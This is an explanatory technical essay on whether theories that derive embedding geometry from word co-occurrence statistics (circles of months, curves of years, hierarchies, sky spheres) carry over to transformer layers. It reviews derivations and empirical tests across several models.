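# Whether theories that derive representation geometry from text statistics extend from word embeddings to deep transformer layers

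## What the theory of static word embeddings derives

Language models represent words as vectors (long lists of numbers), and the vectors for related words tend to form regular shapes. The vectors for the twelve months lie on a circle in calendar order, and those for historical years lie along a curved line. A linear formula can recover a city's latitude and longitude from the vector for its name. Researchers have found these shapes in models of different designs, so the shapes may come from the text on which the models train. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle and the curved line from counts of how often words appear near one another.

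Their proofs concern word embeddings, which are older, much simpler models that give each word one vector. Current language models pass their vectors through dozens of layers, and the vector at a word depends on the preceding text. The circle also appears in those models (the 2026 paper compares its formulas with a small one, Gemma 2 2B), but the proofs do not cover them.

### Vectors with and without context

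A static embedding is a single fixed vector for a word. Word2vec (2013), the best-known program for making static embeddings, gives "bank" the same vector whether the sentence is about a river or a loan. A contextual representation is the vector that a model computes for a word at a given layer. It depends on the preceding text, so "bank" has a different one in each sentence. Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, contain both. They work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts with a fixed vector, which the layers turn into a contextual one. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) used cluster analysis and found that the fixed vectors already contain a range of information about meaning.

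A transformer keeps a vector for each position in the text, starting with the static embedding of the token at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer computes an output from the vector and adds it to the vector, so the vector at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Anything added to the sum stays there unless a later layer adds its negative.

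Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. For a given position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, applies a linear map to the vectors there, and takes their weighted average. It then applies a second linear map and adds the result to the residual stream at the given position. The weights depend on the vectors, so the same word can receive information from different neighbours in different sentences.

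The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is the other half of a transformer layer and acts on each position separately. It applies a linear map, then a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, then a second linear map, and adds the result to the residual stream. MLPs are hard to analyse, and Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their study because they had had much less success understanding them than attention.

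A "zero-layer" transformer is close to a word embedding model. It maps a token to its embedding, then maps the embedding directly to a prediction of the next token. As Elhage and colleagues point out, such a model can at best reproduce how often each word follows each other word, and the product of its two weight matrices approximates a table of those (log) frequencies. Word embedding models approximate a slightly different table in much the same way.

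### What word2vec learns from pair counts

Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j turn up together within a short window of text, and P_i the probability of word i by itself. If words fell independently of one another, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The normalized co-occurrence matrix M* records how far each pair departs from that baseline:

M*(i, j) = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)]

A pair of words that co-occurs as often as chance predicts gets 0. A pair that co-occurs three times as often as chance predicts gets 1, one that never co-occurs gets −2, and no entry exceeds 2. For their main experiments, Karkada and colleagues built this table from the English Wikipedia of November 2023, about 2.7 billion words. They kept the 25,000 most frequent words and counted co-occurrences within 16 words on either side, giving nearer words more weight.

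Word2vec never builds such a table. It runs through the text, nudging the vectors of words that occur together towards each other and the vectors of randomly drawn pairs apart. That procedure nonetheless comes very close to compressing M*, as Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, showed. The loss that word2vec minimizes depends on the vectors only through their inner products. They replaced it with its second-order Taylor approximation in those products, and chose the weights on word pairs so that each entry of the table counts equally. Completing the square then turns the loss into

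(g/4) ‖W Wᵀ − M*‖² + constant

where row i of W is the vector of word i and g is a constant. Training therefore looks for vectors whose inner products match M* as closely as possible.

With 25,000 words and only a few hundred or a thousand dimensions, an exact match is out of reach. A classical theorem of linear algebra (Eckart–Young–Mirsky) gives the best compromise, which is to keep the eigenvectors of M* with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector here is a pattern of numbers, one per word, that M* multiplies by a constant and otherwise leaves alone. The constant is the eigenvalue. Up to a rotation of the whole space, coordinate m of word i is

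w_i(m) = √λ_m · φ_m(i)

which is the value of the m-th eigenvector φ_m at that word, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue λ_m. Everything about the geometry of the embeddings now follows from the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of a table of counts.

Levy and Goldberg had already shown in 2014 that word2vec, given unlimited dimensions, would reproduce the table of pointwise mutual information (PMI), log(P_ij / P_i P_j). M* approximates that table closely, with the first correction only at third order. But their result didn't establish which compressed version a model with limited dimensions learns. Compressing PMI directly works badly because its entries go to minus infinity for pairs that never co-occur, and the model uses up capacity fitting them. On a standard test of analogies ("man is to woman as king is to ..."), word2vec scored 68.0%, direct factorization of M* 66.3% and direct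 factorization of PMI 8.4%, all with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 200 dimensions and the same Wikipedia text. So the approximations reduce accuracy only slightly, at least on this test.

The 2025 paper also finds that when training starts from very small random vectors, the model learns the eigenvectors one at a time, strongest first, each in a time roughly proportional to 1/λ. The paper proves its result for the final embeddings, but its derivation of the path from a random start is not yet rigorous, though Karkada and colleagues conjecture that it could be made so. A small embedding dimension and a short training run therefore both keep the strong patterns and drop the weak ones.

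### The months, step by step

Karkada and colleagues assume that the 12 × 12 submatrix of M* for the months has translation symmetry, meaning that the entry for two months depends only on the gap between them. January and March then have the same entry as June and August, or November and January. If C(g) is the entry at a gap of g months, where g runs from 0 to 6, January's row is C(0), C(1), and so on up to C(6), then back down to C(1) for December. Each later row is the previous one moved one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping round to the front, so the submatrix is circulant.

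The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are the same whatever its entries. For example, a cosine wave that goes round once a year has the value cos(2πj/12) at month j. Multiplying it by the table gives, at month j, the sum of the wave's values over all twelve months, each weighted by C at that month's distance from j. The months g steps before and after j have equal weight, and cos(θ − a) + cos(θ + a) = 2 cos θ cos a, so the sum is a constant times cos(2πj/12). The matching sine wave is multiplied by the same constant. The cosine and sine waves that go round two, three, four or five times a year behave the same way, each pair with its own constant. Together with a flat pattern and one that alternates between +1 and −1, these waves (Fourier modes) make up all twelve eigenvectors. The text determines only their eigenvalues, and through them their sizes.

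By the factorization result, the first pair gives month j the coordinates √λ₁ cos(2πj/12) and √λ₁ sin(2πj/12), up to a common factor. The months therefore lie on a circle, with consecutive months 30 degrees apart. Researchers usually view such vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which subtracts the mean and then finds the directions of greatest variation. Subtracting the mean removes the flat pattern, so the first two principal components show the circle if the once-a-year pair has the largest remaining eigenvalue.

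Whether it does depends on C. On Wikipedia the association between months falls off roughly exponentially with the gap, and the theory models it that way, adding up the contributions of the nearest January, the following one, the previous one and so on. The year occupies an interval of length 2, which makes the wavenumber of the n-th wave k_n = πn. In the limit of many evenly spaced items its amplitude is

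a_n = √(2s / (1 + s²k_n²))

where s is the distance over which the association drops by a factor of e (about 2.7). Take s = 0.5 as an illustration, which is a quarter of the year, or three months. The first three amplitudes are then about 0.54, 0.30 and 0.21. The exact formula for twelve items gives nearly the same, 0.55, 0.32 and 0.23. Since variance goes as the square of amplitude, the circle carries about three times the variance of the next pair. A plot in two dimensions shows little else. Add a third dimension and the twice-a-year wave lifts and lowers the rim of the circle twice, which produces the saddle that the literature calls a Pringle, after the potato crisp. The faster waves add finer ripples.

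Real counts obey the symmetry only roughly. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, checked it on a small Wikipedia corpus of 17 million words. They replaced each month-month entry in the table with the average over all pairs of months with the same gap, and these averages accounted for most of the variation in the original table (R² of 0.87). The first four coordinates of the embeddings matched the predicted waves with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the month labels were shuffled. The median step from one month to the next was 31 degrees in the first plane and 66 degrees in the second, compared with theoretical values of 30 and 60.

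The simple version of the theory assumes that M* has no negative eigenvalues, but on Wikipedia about half are negative. Word2vec normally uses separate vectors for a word and for its neighbours, so it can also learn eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues. The inner products between word vectors then reproduce a version of M* in which each eigenvalue is replaced by its absolute value. Karkada and colleagues extend the proof to that case, provided that the symmetry holds separately for the positive and negative parts of the table. Their plots use the simpler version, which they say is why their predictions usually get the shape's proportions right but not its overall size.

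### Years, maps and other symmetries

Years do not wrap around as months do, so they require a separate proof. The table for 1700 to 2020 still depends only on the gap between years, but the first year has no neighbours before it and the last has none after, so the matrix is no longer circulant. For an exponential C, the eigenvectors are still sines and cosines (with the cosines shifted to average zero), and the amplitude formula is unchanged. The wavenumbers, however, now depend on s and are no longer whole multiples of π. The first satisfies k₁ = π − arctan(s k₁), which at s = 0.5 gives about 2.29, or roughly three quarters of a full wave across the span of years. A companion equation gives about 3.47 for the second, or a little over one wave. The modes also come singly, with unequal amplitudes, rather than in matched pairs as for the months. Plotted together, the leading two form an open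 horseshoe instead of a circle.

The measured curve for years follows this prediction closely, except for kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about those wars that the war years co-occur with different words than neighbouring years do, which weakens the symmetry. The curve deviates where the assumption is least plausible, which is mild evidence for the explanation.

Linear decoding follows from the same mathematics. A linear formula applied to the first r modes is a truncated Fourier series for the date, and Karkada and colleagues prove that its squared error on a periodic one-dimensional sequence shrinks at least as fast as 1/r. For places on a two-dimensional map, the bound shrinks more slowly, as 1/√r. The 48 contiguous US states do not sit on a regular grid, so their eigenvectors have no formula and must be computed numerically. When computed from distance alone,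 they vary slowly across the country, and the leading components of the word embeddings look similar.

Storan and colleagues extended the theory beyond shifts along a line or round a circle, proving a version for any finite group of symmetries and for continuous ones such as the rotations of a sphere. Their musical example uses the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales, where the symmetry consists of transposing or inverting a chord. The counts fit this symmetry about as well as the counts for months fit theirs (R² of 0.82). In the leading plane of the embeddings, the chords form the circle of fifths, which music theorists have long used to arrange keys, and their positions match the derived ones with a cosine of 0.98. These theorems too are about word embeddings, and Storan and colleagues say that applying them to the inside of a language model "rests on an empirical premise".

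### Why the circle survives without the month counts

So far the embeddings had as many dimensions as M* has independent patterns. Their inner products could therefore reproduce the table entry by entry, and the shape of the months depended only on the months' own 144 entries. Embeddings in use have far fewer dimensions, and the shape then no longer depends only on those entries. Karkada and colleagues took the Wikipedia table of 25,000 words, set every month-month entry to zero, the value for words that occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, and recomputed the embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order (leaving out "May", because its use as a verb distorts its vector), and their inner products came close to the deleted entries.

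The information must have come from other words. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" more often near "August". Many other words are also seasonal, and each carries information about where every month belongs. A smaller version of the experiment supports this. When the table contained only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, with the month-month entries still at zero, the circle reappeared. Replacing the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen" left the months in no clear order. As more seasonal words were added, the reconstruction error fell in proportion to one over the square root of their number. It fell more slowly with randomly chosen words.

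To explain this the paper treats the time of year, t, as a latent variable, one that the text never records but that influences which words occur. Each seasonal word i has a favourite time t_i, and its probability rises and falls around it:

P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − t_i))

where g is a bump centred on zero that averages out to nothing over the year. Suppose that two words occur independently once the season is fixed. Averaging over the year then gives P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) · (1 + K(t_i − t_j)), where K measures how far two copies of the bump overlap. So the dependence on the gap alone, which the theory had to assume for the months, follows here from the model, and it holds for all the seasonal words at once.

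Robustness then comes from the number of seasonal words. With N such words spread evenly over the year, the table is a circulant matrix of size N, and its leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to N. The deletion affects 144 entries of M*, each at most 2 in absolute value, so by Weyl's inequality it shifts each eigenvalue by at most 24, however large the vocabulary. Once the gaps between the leading eigenvalues are much larger than 24, their eigenvectors barely change, and neither do the embeddings made from them. A model with very many dimensions is not robust in this way, because it can also reproduce the deleted block.

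The proof is for the limit of large N, and real seasonal words are surely not spread evenly over the calendar. Words also have more in common than season. An appendix to the paper adds yes-or-no attributes such as gender to the model. The eigenvectors then separate cleanly into seasonal and attribute ones, but only because the model lets season and attributes act independently. An earlier paper, *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025), explained in a similar way why "king − man + woman ≈ queen" still works after all the word pairs involved are removed from the corpus.

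I would not expect a deep network to need the month-month counts any more than word2vec does.

 

### What a deep network breaks

The derivation relies on four properties of word2vec that a transformer lacks.

In the theory, each word has one vector and M* has one row per word, while a transformer produces a new vector each time a word occurs. Ethayarajh (2019), cited in *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025), found that static embeddings explain less than 5% of the variance in the contextual representations of BERT, an early transformer. That figure covers all the variation between occurrences, though, and the averages for twelve words could still form a circle that accounts for only a small share of it.

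M* depends only on pair counts, so it has no information about three words together, or even about which of two words came first. A transformer has to use both kinds of information to complete "the month before March is".

In the theory of static word embeddings, the training objective is to factorize a fixed table of word co-occurrence statistics. Transformers learn to predict the next token, and with layers between input and output, that loss can't be rewritten as a distance from a fixed table by completing the square. The exact objective may not matter much for the circular arrangement of the months. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), a small transformer that learned to list the words seen so far in a passage also arranged the months in a circle. But that task also depends largely on which words occur together, so it is a modest departure from word2vec.

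Word2vec has no further layers, so the learned vector is its final representation. In a transformer, the learned vector goes into layers where attention mixes it with other vectors and MLPs transform it nonlinearly. These layers might preserve a circle in the input embeddings, distort it, or build a new one for their own computations.

One reason for optimism is that, according to several studies that Karkada and colleagues cite, large models learn pair statistics before more complicated ones. Later learning might then build on the early geometry. It might also overwrite it, and the order of learning alone cannot settle which. That leaves three questions about deep networks:

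1. What could replace M* when a vector depends on the whole preceding text?
2. Do attention and MLP layers keep the shapes that pair counts predict, or change them?
3. Which of the existing analyses comes closest to a theory of deep networks?

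## Tests of the word-count predictions inside language models

The proofs cover only word embeddings, so researchers have to measure whether the predicted shapes also appear in deep networks. Several groups have done so. In some studies the prediction comes entirely from text, while in others it comes partly from the network being tested, which makes a good score much easier to get.

### Months, years and states in Gemma 2 2B

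Gemma 2 2B is a small open model from Google with 26 layers. To get a vector for each month, Karkada and colleagues gave it prompts like "The month of the year is January" and recorded the residual stream at the last token. The prompts for calendar years were like "In the year 1776", and those for states were like "The location of the US state New York". They extracted vectors from every layer, but the figure captions and the appendix on experiments don't specify which layer is plotted.

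Karkada and colleagues used the Wikipedia counts to fit the decay of the association between months, so the predicted curve uses nothing from Gemma. They plotted the predicted circle and Gram matrix (the table of inner products between the vectors) alongside the ones measured in Gemma and, judging by eye, called the agreement excellent.

Years fit the prediction less well. Gemma reads a number digit by digit, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 all end in the same two tokens, and the vector recorded at the last digit starts from the same embedding of "5" for all three. The resulting vectors are similar, and the Gram matrix has bright stripes away from its diagonal. The stripes are consistent with translation symmetry, because whether two years share their last digit depends only on the gap between them. But they contradict the smooth decay with distance, which is the part of the prediction that came from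 the text. In the Wikipedia table each year is a single word, so spelling plays no role. A network's vectors can evidently have the symmetry for reasons unrelated to word co-occurrence.

The results for years also suggest that the layers can produce the predicted shape themselves. Gemma has embeddings for digits but not for a whole year such as 1735, so attention has to bring information about the first three digits to the position of the last one before any vector there can represent the year.

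For the 48 contiguous states, Karkada and colleagues used a theoretical table in which the association between two states falls off exponentially with the distance between their centres. They chose its two constants by eye and report that the result hardly depends on them. They then coloured maps of the country by the leading eigenvectors of this table and by the leading components of vectors from word embeddings, Gemma 2 2B and EmbeddingGemma, a related model that turns a whole text into a single vector. The components of both networks vary slowly across the country, as those of the word embeddings do, though low-dimensional word embeddings follow the geography most faithfully. For Gemma 2 2B, however, they left out the strongest component because it mainly separated states whose names have two tokens, such as West Virginia and New York, from the rest, and the geographic pattern appeared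 in the weaker components.

### "May"

The theory gives each spelling one vector, which is a problem for "May" because the month shares its spelling with the verb. In the 17-million-word Wikipedia sample that Storan and colleagues used, "may" occurs 19,115 times, about six times as often as the other months. Only about 16% of those occurrences look like the month.

Suppose, for example, that a month co-occurs with April ten times as often as chance predicts. Its entry with April in M* is then 2 × (10 − 1) / (10 + 1), or about 1.64. Now suppose that 84% of the word's occurrences are instead a verb with the same spelling, which co-occurs with April exactly as often as chance predicts. The ratio drops from 10 to 0.16 × 10 + 0.84 × 1 = 2.44, and the entry drops to about 0.84. The word's entries with the other months drop in the same way, so "May" ends up out of place on the circle.

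Gemma 2 2B has the same problem when the month's name is the whole prompt. Karkada and colleagues found that "May" then lies off the circle in every layer. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades and the months become more circular from layer to layer, presumably because attention brings in the word "month" from earlier in the sentence. The theory can't explain this improvement because it gives "may" a single fixed vector. Karkada and colleagues list the example among the limitations of their work and say that a theory of it "would be very interesting".

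Storan and colleagues corrected the counts with a hand-written filter that kept an occurrence of "may" only if the word before it was a digit, the two words after it were both digits, or a neighbouring word was another month. The filter raised their average cosine for the months from 0.90 to the 0.96 mentioned earlier. This test used word embeddings, but it hints that a table with separate rows for the same word in different kinds of context could replace M* in a deep network. However, they wrote the filter for one word whose two meanings they already knew. A theory of transformers would need a rule for which contexts get separate rows, and an account of how the layers move the vector from one row to another.

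### Word hierarchies, with the layer fixed in advance

Many words form a hierarchy, unlike months and years, which lie along a circle or a line. Owls, for example, are a kind of bird, and birds are a kind of animal. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extended the theory to these hierarchies. They took their hierarchies from WordNet, a database that links nouns by "is a" relations, and found that the average entry in M* falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in the hierarchy.

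If the entries depend only on that distance, swapping the two branches below any word leaves the table unchanged. When M* multiplies a pattern that is positive on one branch, equally negative on the other and zero elsewhere, the contributions to any word outside the branches cancel, because that word is equally far from both. Inside the branches, the result again has opposite signs on the two sides. The eigenvectors can therefore be chosen so that each one separates the two branches below a single word, apart from a few that depend only on a word's level in the tree. Nava and Wyart prove that, for regular trees, the leading splits of larger subtrees have eigenvalues at least as large as those of smaller subtrees. The embeddings should therefore separate plants from animals before they separate birds from fish.

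To test this, they sampled thousands of 15-word trees from WordNet. They predicted each tree's Gram matrix using a decay curve fitted to Wikipedia counts, then calculated how much its leading eigenvectors overlapped with those of the measured matrix. Word embeddings and the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, an earlier model than the one Karkada and colleagues tested, both matched the prediction much better than they did when the word labels were shuffled. Unembedding vectors are the fixed vectors, one per token, that a model uses to convert its final residual stream into scores for the next token.

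The unembedding result weakens one argument for a special mechanism. Park and colleagues had proposed that a model represents "bird" as "animal" plus a perpendicular component, so that it can switch from bird to fish without changing anything else about the animal. But Nava and Wyart found nearly the same right angles in vectors they built from the fitted decay curve alone.

But unembeddings do not depend on context, so this test stays close to the word embeddings the theory was developed for. In an appendix, Nava and Wyart also tested the residual stream halfway through Gemma 2B (layer 9) and Llama 3.2 1B (layer 8), using a single capitalized word such as "Animal" as the prompt. The overlap with the prediction was higher than for shuffled words but "much weaker" than for the unembeddings.

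I think this weak result deserves more attention than an appendix usually gets, because the prediction was determined by the counts and the layer was set by a simple rule before anyone looked at the scores. Ambiguous words like "May" are unlikely to be the main cause, since Nava and Wyart had filtered out words without a clear main sense. But a single capitalized word is an unusual input for a language model, and the results might be better with another layer or a full sentence.

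### Stars on a sphere

Large language models also represent the positions of objects in the night sky. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) put the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects into 25 prompts, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and recorded the residual stream at the last token. In six of seven open models, a linear formula recovered each object's position on the celestial sphere from the leading components, after being fitted without that object. The median error was 12 to 21 degrees in the best layers. The researchers also asked whether word co-occurrence could explain this spherical arrangement.

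Storan and colleagues proved that if the association between two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the coordinates of the embeddings are spherical harmonics, the equivalent on a sphere of sine and cosine waves on a circle. The three harmonics of degree 1, plotted together, form a sphere. The five of degree 2 and the seven of degree 3 vary faster, like the ripples on the circle of months. A model that stored only three coordinates for each object would have the sphere without the ripples, so the higher-degree harmonics are a new prediction.

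The published vectors for Mistral Large 2 agree with it. The first four components are mostly of degree 1 (there are four because one of them largely separates stars from constellations), the next four are of degree 2, and then degree 3 appears. Five of the seven models follow this order, while Mixtral is borderline and GPT-OSS does not follow it. For each model Storan and colleagues used the layer from which a linear formula best recovers the positions:

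| Model | Layer used | Variance of the Gram matrix that angle in the sky explains (R²) | Variance in position that a linear formula recovers (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 90 of 94 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72 of 88 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46 of 46 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 of 64 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63 of 80 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 56 of 56 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
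| GPT-OSS 120B | 31 of 36 | 0.07 | 0.63 |

Many of these layers are close to the output, and every prompt ends just before the model would name a neighbouring object. The last token's vector may therefore represent the likely answers as much as the object in the question, which would make it quite different from a word embedding.

Storan and colleagues also looked for the sphere in text. From 24 old astronomy books, they selected the four in which co-occurrence correlated with closeness in the sky, about 131,000 words in total. Embeddings from these books put 39 objects on a rough sphere, with an average cosine of 0.55 to their true positions, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects and 0.92 for Mistral Large 2. In simulations, a corpus 32 to 64 times as large would have matched the model. The books are some evidence that text can supply this geometry, but the selection favoured books that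 already had it. In the much larger Wikipedia sample, the correlation between co-occurrence and closeness was only 0.01, partly because many star names have other meanings.

A language model is trained on both kinds of text. If its sky sphere comes from co-occurrence, the relevant counts are probably those from passages about observing the sky, and a prompt about the night sky may make them matter. A single co-occurrence table for the whole corpus would not capture this dependence on context, just as it does not separate the two meanings of "May".

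### Chords, and a prediction from the model's own vectors

Storan and colleagues also tested the predictions on ChordBERT, a small transformer that learns to fill in missing chords in a sequence. They ran Bach's 371 chorales through it and averaged the vectors from all occurrences of each of the 24 major and minor chords, so this test does not depend on a single prompt. In layer 3, the chords form the circle of fifths. The average cosine between predicted and measured positions is 0.91, compared with 0.29 with shuffled chord labels.

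That score is close to the 0.98 for embeddings made from the chorales, but the two scores test different kinds of prediction. The theory takes as input how strongly chords are associated at each musical distance. Storan and colleagues took those values from the chorales for the embeddings, but for ChordBERT they took them from the model's own Gram matrix, by averaging the entries that the symmetry requires to be equal. They also chose layer 3 because its leading components fitted the expected pattern particularly well.

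A network could put January and July at the same point, February and August at the next, and so on, so that the calendar goes round the circle twice a year. The inner product of two months would still depend only on the gap between them, so averaging this network's Gram matrix over equal gaps and computing the eigenvectors would predict its vectors perfectly, but the theory based on Wikipedia counts would fail because it predicts that the once-a-year wave is the largest.

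The ChordBERT score shows that the vectors are nearly symmetric under transposing and inverting chords. Any table with that symmetry has eigenvectors of the predicted form, wherever its entries come from. The symmetry may well come from the music, but the score can't establish that, and it doesn't test whether the counts give the right sizes for the different waves. The analysis of the sky has the same limitation because it also used the Gram matrix of the activations in place of M*. The analysis of the books only partly makes up for this limitation.

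A better test would use the association strengths from ChordBERT's training data, without adjustment, to predict the vectors in a layer chosen beforehand.

### Numbers, and whether architecture matters

Karkada and colleagues conclude from their comparisons that the geometry is "largely governed by task-agnostic and architecture-agnostic principles". Their evidence is fairly narrow, since EmbeddingGemma and Gemma 2 2B are transformers from the same family. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared many more model designs, using the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999.

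When the vectors for numbers were put in numerical order, Fourier modes with periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out from their neighbours in every system, regardless of architecture. The systems included transformers, older recurrent networks and static word embeddings. The same modes stood out even in a plain list of how often each number occurs in the training text.

Fu and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to read off a number's remainder after division by 10, that is, its last digit. They scored it with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means chance and 100 means perfect. All the systems below learned from the same 10 billion tokens:

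| System | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet (a newer recurrent design) | 77.8 |
| word2vec | 29.3 |
| Factorized table of positive PMI | 27.1 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent design) | near 0 |

A simple example shows how the same wave can occur with such different scores. Each number is placed on a line at 5 × (last digit) + B × (remaining digits), so 237 sits at 35 + 23B. With B = 0.03, all numbers ending in 7 lie within 3 units of one another, and a gap separates them from those ending in 8, so a linear classifier can tell the groups apart. With B = 50, the last digits cycle from 0 to 9 repeatedly along the line, and no linear classifier can exceed 10.9% accuracy, where guessing gives 10%. The average positions of the ten groups have the same spacing in both cases, and the strength of the wave depends only on those averages. Fu and colleagues prove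 in general that the wave is necessary but not sufficient for reading off the remainder.

Changes to the training data separate the two properties further. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with a random one drawn from the overall frequencies, the waves remained but the transformer's kappa fell to chance. A periodic pattern among number vectors is therefore weak evidence that co-occurrence shaped them, since frequencies alone can produce it. Kappa was 28.8 when they moved the numbers into unrelated documents but kept their order. It was 40.6 when they cut the original text into two-token pieces, already higher than for word2vec, and 72.0 when the pieces were 64 tokens long.

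All these measurements are of the token embeddings, the part of a transformer most like word2vec. Even in these embeddings, training the model to predict text through the layers above produced an arrangement that methods based on pair counts mostly did not reproduce. Architecture also had a large effect. Adding residual connections to the LSTM, so that each layer adds to a running vector as in a transformer, raised its kappa from near zero to 39.

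This doesn't show that the circle of months depends on architecture. The last digit changes with every step along the number line, whereas the circle comes from the slowest wave, which pair counts should determine best. Fu and colleagues leave months and weekdays to future work. For now, there is good evidence that the presence of periodic components is independent of architecture, but much less evidence that their arrangement relative to everything else in the vectors is.

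### One layer and one template

The twelve month prompts are identical except for the last token, which is the month. Attention carries information only forwards, so everything before the month is processed identically in all twelve runs, and the recorded vector varies only with the month. The template therefore gives one vector per word, as a static embedding does. A circle in those vectors shows that many layers of attention and MLPs can preserve or produce the predicted shape, which the proofs don't guarantee. The circle provides little information about how the vector for "March" varies across ordinary sentences.

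The result can depend on the prompt template. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich replaced their questions about neighbouring objects with general prompts, such as "the temperature of X is", the sky sphere almost disappeared from the eight leading components and was only weakly present in the top 32. The model presumably still encoded the stars' positions somewhere, but they no longer dominated the vector. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had also chosen their original prompts by keeping the kinds that worked best.

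Looking at one layer also doesn't show how its geometry arose. A circle in the middle of the network could have come unchanged from the token embeddings, or earlier layers could have distorted and then rebuilt it. Following "May" through the layers shows that its position changes, and the geometry of the years must form inside the network because they have no embedding of their own. Neither observation identifies the attention heads or MLPs responsible. Identifying them requires tracking what each component adds to the residual stream, or changing that contribution and measuring the effect on the shape.

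## A matrix of contexts and next words

M* has one row per word, so it cannot give "bank" different vectors in different sentences. The most direct remedy is a table with a column for every context, meaning the whole sequence of tokens before the one the model has to predict. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) works out the geometry that such a table implies.

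The context-by-next-word matrix has one column for each distinct context in the training text and one row for each word in the vocabulary. Each entry is the fraction of the context's occurrences in which the word comes next. Most entries are zero because few words can follow any given context. Replacing every positive entry with 1 gives the support matrix S, which records whether each word ever follows each context, but not how often.

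A transformer scores each possible next word by taking the inner product of the word's unembedding vector with the last-layer vector at the end of the context. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. So the columns of the new table correspond to the last-layer vectors of contexts, and the rows correspond to the unembedding vectors that Nava and Wyart tested.

### Letting the context vectors vary freely

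The hard part is how attention and MLPs compute the context vector from the tokens. The unconstrained features model, which researchers first developed for image classifiers, skips it. The vector of each context becomes a free variable, as if the network could produce any vector for any context. Training then amounts to choosing word vectors (the rows of a matrix W) and context vectors (the columns h_j of a matrix H) that minimize

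−Σ_j π_j Σ_z p_jz log softmax_z(W h_j) + (λ/2)(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²)

where π_j is the frequency of context j and p_jz is the fraction of its occurrences that word z follows. The first part is cross-entropy, the usual loss for next-token prediction. The second is weight decay, a penalty on large weights whose strength is λ.

The first part depends on the vectors only through the table of scores L = WH, much as word2vec's loss depends only on inner products. Many pairs of W and H give the same L, and the smallest penalty among them is λ times the sum of L's singular values. (Singular values and singular vectors are the counterparts of eigenvalues and eigenvectors for a rectangular table.) If L = UΣVᵀ is the decomposition into singular vectors and values, the pair with the smallest penalty is W = U√Σ and H = √ΣVᵀ, up to a rotation, which is the same square-root rule that word2vec follows.

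It remains to find L. Softmax gives a word zero probability only if its score is infinitely far below the others, so training keeps lowering the scores of words that never follow a context. Zero counts, which made the PMI table hard to compress, here determine the geometry. Zhao and colleagues let λ shrink to zero, which they use as a stand-in for very long training without weight decay. If the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, they prove that the scores approach

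L ≈ L_in + R · L_mm

with R growing without limit. L_in stays finite and gives the possible next words of each context their correct relative frequencies. L_mm is the table with the smallest sum of singular values in which all the possible next words of a context have equal scores and every other word scores at least 1 lower. It depends on the support matrix alone.

Because R keeps growing, L_mm eventually determines the directions of all the vectors. If two contexts have the same possible next words, their vectors come to point in the same direction, no matter how much the frequencies of those words differ between the contexts.

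L_mm takes a lot of computation, so Zhao and colleagues approximate it with the centred support matrix, which is S with each column's mean subtracted. They prove that the two matrices are equal when every set of k words is the support of exactly one context, and they give a numerical test that can confirm equality in other cases. For the remaining cases, they conjecture that the two matrices have similar geometry.

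### Two small examples

Suppose that the vocabulary consists of "cat", "dog", "apple" and "orange". After "She stroked the", the next word is "cat" nine times out of ten and otherwise "dog". After "He fed the", the two animals are equally common. After "They peeled the", the next word is one of the fruits. In the order cat, dog, apple, orange, the centred columns are

- She stroked the: (½, ½, −½, −½)
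- He fed the: (½, ½, −½, −½)
- They peeled the: (−½, −½, ½, ½)

A single pattern accounts for the whole table, so all the vectors lie along one line. The stroking and feeding contexts coincide, and the peeling context points in the opposite direction. This table passes the test for equality with L_mm, so the prediction is exact.

The model still has to give "cat" a higher probability after "stroked" than after "fed". L_in therefore scores "cat" above "dog" by log 9, about 2.2, in the stroking context and scores them equally in the feeding one. These differences stay fixed while the gap between animals and fruit keeps widening, so the cosine between the two contexts' scores rises from 0.79 at a gap of 2 to 0.99 at a gap of 10. Frequencies determine everything in M*, but here they affect only the part of the table that stops growing.

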